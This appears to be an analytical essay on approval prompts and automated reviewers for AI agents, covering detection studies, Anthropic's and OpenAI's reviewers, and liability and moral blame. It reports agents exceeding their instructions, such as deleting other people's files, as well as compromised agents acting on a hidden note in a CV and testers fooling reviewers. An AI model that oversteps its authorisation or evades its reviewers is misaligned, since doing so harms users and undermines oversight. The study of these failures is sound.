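Making users deliberate doesn't always help them catch mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which forced deliberation reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in single decisions. But three deliberation exercises failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

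In *Are You Sure?*, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, such as a recruiting assistant influenced by a hidden note in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong. Security warnings often made people trust the agent more, apparently because they took a warning as a sign of openness. *Are You Sure?* concludes that a warning should interrupt the user and give her something quick to check. "These tickets are for Sunday. You asked for Saturday" does both, unlike "This agent may make mistakes." However, software that could write the warning about the tickets could also have corrected the date.

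The same study tried training people with a simulated attack. Afterwards, more than 90% of one group said they would be more cautious. The paper describes this group in one place as people who perceived the risk and in another as people the agent had deceived. In either case, people who say they will be more cautious may not catch the next attack, and extra caution might only lead to more false alarms. *Looks Fine to Me* provides somewhat better evidence. Programmers in that study fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, but they had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group without the feedback.

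### Catching more and feeling better

The next table separates evidence that people catch more from evidence that they like a change or feel safer with it.

| Change | Evidence of better detection | Evidence of comfort or convenience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software screens out harmless actions (Yan) | None: people blocked 53.9% of overreach, against 59.6% when asked about everything | 22 seconds saved; similar feeling of control |
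| Users write their own rules (Yan) | Worse: 39.6% blocked | Similar feeling of control |
| Checks during the task (Zhou and colleagues) | No catch rate reported | 81% preferred them; tasks took 13.5% less time |
| Prompt shows the consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | Catch rate of 75.8%, against 45.0% for a short description; gain over a full log uncertain | Less comfortable: more work than a short description |
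| Approval tied to the exact action (Kodathala and colleagues) | None from people; language models caught 98% instead of 30% | Not tested on people |
| AgentTrace (Peng and Li) | 3.8 of 5 risks found instead of 2.1, by 12 people; false alarms not counted | Feeling of control rose from 3.4 to 5.8 out of 7 |
| Countdown and undo (Yan) | Proposed but not tested | Not tested |
| Questioning a plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Less overreliance in writing tasks | People thought another exercise was more helpful |
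| Training with a simulated attack (*Are You Sure?*) | No test of later detection | Over 90% of one group said they were more cautious |

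## What does a user add when software already screens each action?

In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers stopped 13.6%. Given that gap, a user who also reads each prompt may not add anything.

### What the software checks, and when it asks

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code checks each action. The user's own rules come first and can allow an action, forbid it or require an approval prompt. The software suspends rules so broad that they would permit almost anything, such as one allowing every Python command. If no rule applies, the agent may read files and edit most files in the project folder. A second model checks nearly everything else, including most commands.

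The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. As a result, it may lack information it needs to judge an action. If the agent cancels job 4127, for example, the name of the job's owner may appear only in a list that the model doesn't receive.

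The model first makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about whatever it flagged. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through more bad actions. Of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the full process missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

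When the software blocks an action, the user usually sees a notification rather than a request for approval, and the agent looks for another way to do the job. Claude Code goes back to approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the reviewer as an option in March. In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same three plans, which would bring automated review to many users who aren't programmers.

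Automatic approval is already the default in the Chrome side panel that runs Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The agent must still ask before it enters sensitive information or grants another service access to an account. Anthropic advises users to "stay close" when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer, which checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's, it receives what the agent has read. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, the reviewer refused seven actions. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that the user still gets some requests directly, such as those for permission to operate an app on her computer.

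Some products drop the approval prompts without adding a separate reviewer. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an Autopilot mode in which agents "approve their own actions" (GitHub, 2026).

### Six extra catches in 1,053

Anthropic ran its reviewer on the same 1,053 commands it had planted for testers to see. It published the totals and two of the four possible combinations, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

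| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the software or the tester could stop a command, together they would stop 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers could have helped most by refusing the commands the software missed, but they refused only 5.2% of those (six of 116, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%), compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Anthropic doesn't describe the 116 commands, but some may have been hard for both the software and the testers to catch because they resembled routine commands, as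 "npm run analyze" did for players of the approval game.

Catches like those six would take a lot of time in ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who answered every prompt as the testers did would add one catch for every 175,500 prompts, or about 98 hours of clicking at two seconds per prompt.

A careful reader who recognised half of the commands the software missed would raise the combined rate to 94.5%. The gain of 0.6 points is a fair estimate for people who click through a long queue, but it is probably too low for somebody checking a single change to a company's database.

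The calculation also assumes that the user can only add refusals. If she can overrule the software, she may make things worse. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the software blocked. If they had made the final decision on each block and answered the same way, only 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%) would have stayed blocked.

A real user would presumably take more care if she knew that software had blocked an action. But many blocks would be mistaken. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of safe ones, only 18% of the actions it blocks are dangerous. Overruling it would be correct about four times out of five, and that kind of experience teaches people to click "allow". As a safeguard, Codex lets a user approve one blocked action but sends the request back to the reviewer, which can refuse it again.

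### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in ordinary use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of at least 7 out of 10, which includes deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

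This is better evidence than the planted commands in one respect, because the harm was real and the users were doing their own work. But it doesn't show that automated review cut harm by more than half.

Anthropic's percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two arrangements were equally dangerous. For example, there could be 10,000 sessions of each kind, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each group. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automated, which matches Anthropic's result. To rule this out, we would need to know the total number of sessions of each kind and how many the systems flagged.

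Users also chose their own settings, which could bias a comparison of manual and automatic sessions in either direction. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who followed its advice did their riskiest work in manual sessions. But people also tend to leave an agent on automatic for long jobs, which offer more chances for something to go wrong.

Many users had written rules that skip the approval prompts, so a command could run under "manual approval" without anyone reading it. The automated mode suspends the broadest of these rules, and part of its advantage may therefore come from checking commands that nobody was checking before. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the software judges commands better than a person who reads them.

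The grading model is another weakness. It had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action, which is the judgement Anthropic's reviewer most often gets wrong. If both models wrongly treat a vague request as consent, the reviewer allows the harmful action and the grader doesn't count it as unrequested.

People have sometimes deliberately fooled the software that reviews agents' actions. Anthropic strengthened its reviewer after outside testers got harmful actions past it, and a repeat test found fewer misses but still some. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer can also be misled. Neither company guarantees that its reviewer will catch every harmful action.

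### When the machine is the better judge

Experiments on people working with AI give some reason to expect that a user adds only a little when software already screens each action. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23). The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. However, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, there was no overall effect in either direction when the analysis was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

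The same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) have since built a version that updates itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better by itself, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some coding errors probably remain.

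These averages cover many kinds of task, so we can't use them to estimate the effect of approval prompts. The effect also depends on how the user's decisions are combined with the software's. A user who can only refuse actions the software has allowed can't reduce the share of harmful actions caught, but she can block safe actions and cause delays. A user who makes the final decision can also overrule the software's correct refusals.

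In the newer analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The studies differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. For agents, one sensible division would be for software to judge whether an action is dangerous and for the user to decide what she wants.

### What the user knows and the software doesn't

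In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its screening software had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so agents have to guess. In one test, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up, and three of them destroyed an old settings file.

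In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps automated reviewers to be told what the user has authorized. They gave 128 technical tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to remove old experiment files. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only her own files, but her request doesn't include that limit, and the agent deletes a colleague's files.

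The three products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the answer key. Anthropic's 89% catch rate was for a different kind of action. Its planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many of these actions would have been proper if the files had belonged to the user. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger model didn't help Codex's reviewer, whose misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84.

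Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which objects the agent could change, such as only those owned by Alex. They gave the reviewers the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the added sentence | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With the added sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
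| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

One sentence reduced both kinds of error, so the reviewers had become better at telling the two kinds of action apart, not just stricter. The sentence also helped the agents, none of which proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they repeated all the tasks with it.

These results measure how much a perfect answer from the user would help. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key and used deliberately ambiguous tasks. Real users will forget restrictions or get them wrong, but their answers could still help. If half the requests to Claude Code had included the right sentence and the rest had stayed the same, its reviewer would have missed about 38% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 67%. Wrong sentences might do harm, but the study didn't test any.

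Software could look up who owns something once it was clear that ownership mattered, but what the user cares about is harder to find without asking her. The parent buying museum tickets may or may not be happy to pay $12 more for tickets she can return. If she later asks an agent to clear duplicate photos from her laptop, software can identify nearly identical files and check for a backup, but it can't tell that the blurrier of two pictures is the one in which her father is laughing. An agent might guess some of this from her past approvals, but she gave some of those without reading what she was approving.

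### Asking only those questions

There is only indirect evidence that people would do better if software screened for danger and users were asked only about their intentions, and some of it suggests they would not, though this is a natural way to divide the work.

People seem to want agents to ask clarifying questions. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, six of the 12 participants liked it when the agent asked them to clarify a request, or wished it would do so more often. One wanted an agent that recommends restaurants to start by asking about the budget and whether anyone is vegan. Two wanted the agent to ask all its questions in a single interruption. Four wanted approval prompts to let them propose an alternative, because neither "allow" nor "refuse" matched what they wanted. But people have also liked designs that didn't help them catch problems.

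In Yan's more discouraging experiment, the participants who set general rules in advance blocked the least overreach, perhaps because the rules were too abstract to set well. The answer to "May the agent read private information?", for example, depends on the information and the reason for reading it. A user can answer a more specific question, such as "Should I delete only your files, or your colleagues' as well?", without understanding a command or predicting its effects, but Yan didn't test questions of that kind.

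Asking users fewer questions isn't enough by itself. Yan's participants were no better at refusing overreach when they were prompted less often, and they still saw the same kind of prompt.

The agent also has to know what to ask. In the file-deletion task, nothing in the request suggests that ownership is in doubt. An agent that asked about every unstated detail would soon be as tiresome as one that asked about every command. One solution is to attach a standard question to each risky kind of action, such as "Whose files are these?" for deletion and "Up to how much?" for payment. Researchers could compare this approach with ordinary prompts and with software alone, using people's own files and errands. They would need to ask participants a week later what they regretted, because an answer key written in advance can't include those regrets.

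Anthropic's automated mode currently nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. The user can still state her limits without being asked. If she writes "don't push" or "wait until I review", Anthropic's automated reviewer treats this as a reason to block matching actions until she lifts the restriction. In a long session, though, Claude Code may condense the conversation and lose the message, which can remove the restriction. If a restriction has to last, it is better to add a rule in the settings that forbids the action outright.

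## Who is held responsible for an action the user approved?

Suppose the parent asks her agent to book a child's birthday party at the museum for Saturday. The agent fills in the booking form and shows an approval prompt: "Submit booking and pay $900?" She clicks "allow", but the agent has picked Sunday, and the museum doesn't give refunds. The agent has also attached her guest list to the form, with ten families' addresses and the children's allergies. The date was on the checkout page beside the prompt, but nothing on her screen showed that the guest list was attached.

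Responsibility for an approved action can mean several things. Legal liability concerns whom a court would order to pay. Contractual risk concerns the losses the user accepted by agreeing to the product's terms. Moral blame depends on who was careless or acted badly. Someone also bears the immediate loss, regardless of who might later be held liable under the law or the contract.

In practice the parent bears the $900 loss first, because the museum has her money and she has to persuade somebody to return it. A lawyer would probably cost more than the party did, so she depends more on the museum's goodwill and her bank's dispute process than on a court. The ten families lose privacy, although they never used the agent. The agent's maker loses nothing unless the parent cancels her subscription or makes a claim.

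### What she agreed to

The "Dots and Agentic Features" section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (13 November 2026 version) makes users responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares on their behalf. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agent. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. If a purchase goes wrong, they must promptly raise the error with their bank or payment provider.

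Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on her behalf. She also acknowledges that actions may not work as she intended, and that she shouldn't rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy". She can check an answer before she uses it, but she has to check a nonrefundable payment before the agent makes it, so the approval prompt may be her only chance. Anthropic's terms for customers of its Irish company contain the same clause on actions. Google also expects users to monitor its Chrome agent.

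Anthropic excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows and caps any remaining liability at $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater. A parent paying $20 a month could recover at most $120, or 13% of the cost of the party. OpenAI's Terms of Use have long had a similar cap of $100 or the last 12 months' fees.

Anthropic's terms include an indemnity, which is the user's promise to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims related to their use of the agent's actions. If one of the ten families sued Anthropic over the leaked addresses on the guest list, the company could try to make the parent pay, and the bill could exceed the cost of the party. A court might not allow this against a consumer, depending on the country.

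OpenAI does cover some of its business customers against claims that its models' output infringes somebody's intellectual property, unless the customers disabled or ignored its safety features. An AI company can therefore agree to carry some of the risk of its product. The terms for agents contain no similar promise to consumers about mistaken payments or leaked files.

### Did the terms change when approval became automatic?

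Anthropic did not change users' responsibility for an agent's actions when it first let software approve those actions for them. Its consumer terms took effect in October 2025, five months before it introduced its automated reviewer as an option. The same terms were still in force in July 2026, a month before automated review became the default for many users.

OpenAI changed its terms to add a section on agents, which ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, dates to 30 September 2026. Before that, the closest clause made users "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps" (ConductAtlas, *User Solely Responsible For App Actions*, 2026). OpenAI kept that clause and added one for agents' actions. The new section's title suggests that OpenAI wrote it for the launch of a product, "dots", rather than because of any switch to automatic approval.

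ConductAtlas counts clauses of the older type on 282 of the 352 platforms it follows, which would make OpenAI's clause quite ordinary. But the category is so broad that it includes Glassdoor's rule that users must keep their passwords secret.

Neither company's terms distinguish between an action the user approved and one that software approved for her. Under both contracts, a parent who clicked "allow" has accepted the same responsibility as one who never saw a prompt. The click may still matter to a bank, a court or the other families.

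### Contracts and payments in the United States

The museum can probably hold the parent to the booking. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, and New York has a similar law. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The parent chose the agent, gave it the task and approved the payment, so she would have trouble arguing that the booking wasn't hers.

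The model law lets a person undo a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A typical example is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The rule fits the museum party badly, because the parent's own agent made the error and the museum's checkout page displayed the date.

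Payment law protects people mainly against unauthorised payments. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit for debit cards and bank transfers is also $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, but it rises if she waits longer. A payment is unauthorised, roughly, if someone without authority made it and the customer got no benefit from it. The parent authorised this payment and is getting a party on Sunday in return.

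Her position would be stronger if a prompt injection had made the agent pay a fraudster without asking her, but the bank might still point out that she had given the agent her card details. Under debit card rules, a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave her card or access code to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Congress wrote those rules with relatives and employees in mind, and it isn't obvious how "person" applies to software.

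The ten families signed nothing, so the terms don't bind them, and they could sue the parent, the museum or the agent's maker. But a federal court would require them to show a concrete harm, which is difficult if the museum's booking clerk simply deleted the file.

### Whom the European rules bind

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. Article 26 requires deployers, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, to have competent people oversee these systems.

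Neither article legally makes the parent an overseer. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A shopping agent also isn't usually a high-risk system, since that category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A freelance developer who uses an agent for work can be a deployer, but Article 26 applies to her only if the system is high-risk.

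Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date matters to hospitals and banks, but not to the parent, because the duties will never apply to her.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could help consumers more directly. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The maker can't use its terms to exclude this liability. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

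But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover wasted money or a breach of privacy by itself, so the parent couldn't use it to recover her $900 and the families couldn't use it to claim for their leaked addresses. If the agent had deleted the parent's family photographs, she might have a claim.

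Her click could still count against her in that case. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A maker could argue that she approved the deletion, and the court would then have to decide whether approving it was careless, based on what the prompt displayed.

### What courts have decided about other machines

Several courts have ruled on nearby questions, though none of these cases involved a consumer who approved an AI agent's action.

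In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate for a cryptocurrency. The court held that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing the trades. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, which they could do because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. An agent built on a language model doesn't always do the same thing. If a parent tells one to "book the party" and it chooses Sunday, what she was thinking when she typed the instruction reveals much less about why it chose that day.

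In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. That chatbot was speaking for the airline, while the parent's agent was acting for her, so by the same logic the museum could treat the agent's booking as hers.

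In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away from the road to find his phone, and the car killed a young woman. Tesla argued that the driver was to blame. The US jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. A supervisor's failure therefore doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer. But the case concerned a death, and few people would bring a comparable lawsuit over an AI agent's minor mistake.

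### Proposals to move the line

Some US legislators want developers to bear more liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If "third parties" means people other than the user, the ten families might have a claim against the agent's developer, but the parent would still have lost $900. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

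*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes holding both users and developers liable for crimes involving AI agents, including those an agent commits by going beyond a lawful instruction. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. The software has none, the user didn't intend the crime, and the developer couldn't foresee it, so there may be nobody to convict. Under the proposal, users who run risks that are common knowledge would face strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, while those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would face offences based on intent. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

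Many cases under such a rule would depend on what counts as "common knowledge." Most people know that an agent can pick the wrong day, but far fewer know that it can attach a file without listing it in the prompt. Peng and Li's interviews suggest that people have only a patchy idea of what an agent can reach. Treating such behavior as common knowledge would make people liable for risks they had no reason to consider.

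### The moral crumple zone

The families will probably blame the parent, because they know her and she clicked the button. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such blame can be misplaced. A person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

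One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American journalists focused on the pilots' confusion. They wrote less about Airbus, which knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

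Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot can be at fault. An approval prompt can have the same effect. The parent's agent was supposed to ask before paying, and it did, so by that standard the agent worked correctly and the parent was at fault.

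The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant resembles the case of the missing attachment. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they misjudged the level and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error.

Elish objects that the public focuses on the last person to touch the controls and overlooks the people who designed the controls, ignored the faulty parts or wrote the procedures. She doesn't argue that the operators did nothing wrong or that automation is bad, and she notes that automation has made flying much safer.

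Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made it report that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press and the courts focused on the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already spent months on the causes, and because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

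By that reasoning, the parent deserves different amounts of blame for her two mistakes. Nothing on the screen could have warned her about the guest list, so she was in the same position as the technicians. With the date, she was closer to the Air France pilots, who had the information they needed but in a setting that made it hard to use. The families can't distinguish the two mistakes in this way unless somebody works out what the prompt displayed.

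The example closest to an approval prompt is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would decide on its own when to change lanes, but the driver would have to "sign off" by clicking the turn signal. Elish cites it as a case in which the human backup is "at once superfluous and essential". The car can change lanes without the driver, but the company needs the click so it can say the driver remained in charge.

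Elish writes about public perceptions of highly publicised accidents and says that legal liability is outside her scope, but her best-known recent case did reach a court. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while that software drove. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver may still have deserved some blame, since police said she had been streaming a television show.

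### Oversight as an excuse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require a person to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in decisions about bail or welfare. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Green concludes that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them.

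The second flaw follows from the first. An agency wants to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes. When critics object, the agency replies that a human will check every decision, which reassures people enough for it to go ahead. The human misses most of the mistakes, and when one comes to light, the agency and the vendor can both blame the person who approved it. Without the oversight rule, the agency might have had to improve the algorithm or abandon it.

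Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

Consumer agents differ from government algorithms in ways that weaken the comparison. The parent chose to use an agent and can stop, while a welfare claimant can't choose another welfare office. Companies also compete, so one whose agent keeps booking the wrong day will lose customers. But the ten families are in much the same position as the claimant, because they had no say in whether an agent handled their addresses. Telling them that the user approved the action is no better an answer to their complaint than telling the claimant that a caseworker checked the decision.

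Anthropic's recent behaviour is partly a counterexample. The company looked for evidence that its approval prompts worked, roughly as Green asks government agencies to do, and published the poor results, when it could have kept the prompts as an excuse. However, its consumer terms still made the user responsible for everything the agent did.

### What a click consents to

A good reply to Elish and Green is that an approval prompt does more than catch errors. When the parent clicks, she also decides that this party is worth $900 of her money, and only she is entitled to make that decision. Even a perfectly accurate agent would need it from her. If prompts were removed because people are bad at spotting malicious commands, users would lose some control over their own money and files, and they might reasonably resent it.

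People who consent to an action also have a reason to accept some of its consequences. Someone who knowingly buys a non-refundable museum ticket can't fairly complain when the museum keeps the money. If companies had to refund every purchase a customer later regretted, they would make agents that refused to buy anything expensive, or they would charge everyone more.

But people consent only to what they understand they are agreeing to. The parent agreed to spend $900 on a party. She arguably agreed to Sunday too, though she never meant to, since the date was in front of her. She did not agree to send the guest list, because nothing indicated that she was sending it. Even if a prompt had mentioned the file, she couldn't have consented for the ten families, because their addresses weren't hers to give away.

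Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that users can control an agent without approving each action. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that sorts her email, drafts replies and arranges meetings, handling too many items an hour for her to approve each one. They say she should instead give the agent an agenda of rules, values and limits in advance, including when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she should inspect what it did and revise the agenda.

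On this account the user also remains responsible in a sense that Baum and colleagues call "strict moral answerability". She owes the people affected an explanation even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The parent would owe the families a phone call to explain how their addresses got out, and probably an apology. This doesn't imply that she owes them money or behaved badly.

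They also distinguish four places where control can break down, each of which points to a different person. In the party case, they might look like this:

- *Specification*: the parent never said that the guest list was private.
- *Translation*: she did say so, but the software turned her instruction into a rule that covered emails and not booking forms.
- *Compliance*: the rule was right, and the agent broke it.
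- *Inspection*: a log recorded the attachment in time for her to ask the museum to delete it, but she never looked.

The user is mostly responsible in the first and last situations, and the developer is mostly responsible in the middle two. OpenAI's terms similarly ask the user to set clear instructions and limits and to review the results, but they make her responsible for the agent's actions in all four situations. Under the philosophical account, she has to answer for what happened, and the contract may also require her to pay for it.

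This reply works only if the earlier opportunity was real. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a person may have an illusion of control, writing an agenda and wrongly believing that the agent will follow it. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved each action. To think of forbidding an agent that is booking a party from accessing her guest list, the parent would also have to foresee that it might do so.

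### When the software leaves only one choice

How responsible people feel depends partly on how much the software lets them decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and a sound alerted the participant. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

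A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated how responsible they, the AI and the developer were on a scale from 1 to 7.

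The researchers compared the groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which puts all the answers in order and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Its result, H, can be turned into a share:

share of the variation in ranks explained by the group = H ÷ (number of participants − 1)

| Measure | H | Share explained | Difference between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own moral responsibility | 98.87 | 36% | Lower with one option than with two, four or six |
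| Feeling of having caused the crash | 58.58 | 21% | Weaker without a choice |
| Feeling of having understood the situation | 18.56 | 7% | Weaker without a choice |
| The AI's moral responsibility | 11.35 | 4% | One option differed from six |
| Correct decisions in the first nine videos | 128.88 | 47% | Better with one option than with more |

People felt much less responsible when they had only one option. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference, so a small amount of choice was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility. People made better decisions only when the AI had removed every wrong answer, and at that point they were contributing very little.

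People who felt less responsible for a crash didn't clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. The abstract reports no change for the AI either, but the paper's results include a small difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

An approval prompt resembles the one-option version, since the agent proposes a single action and the user accepts or rejects it. But rejecting the action couldn't save the drone, and participants rejected it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The parent could have prevented both mistakes by clicking "refuse", so she may feel more responsible than these participants did. A prompt in the middle of a long task may feel more like the drone decisions, because refusing it can leave the work half done.

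The participants were also judging themselves after a simulated crash that hurt nobody, so the experiment doesn't show how onlookers would have divided the blame. If users feel less responsible for actions an agent has chosen, but are held fully responsible under their contracts and by their neighbours, many will be surprised when something goes wrong. They may also check less carefully beforehand, though Faas and colleagues didn't test that.

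### Does the step protect anyone?

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she contributed to it and understood enough about what she was doing. The ratings in the drone experiment match these two conditions. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that give people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. Mitchell and colleagues think consumer agents are already close to this, because the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the tools they would need for it.

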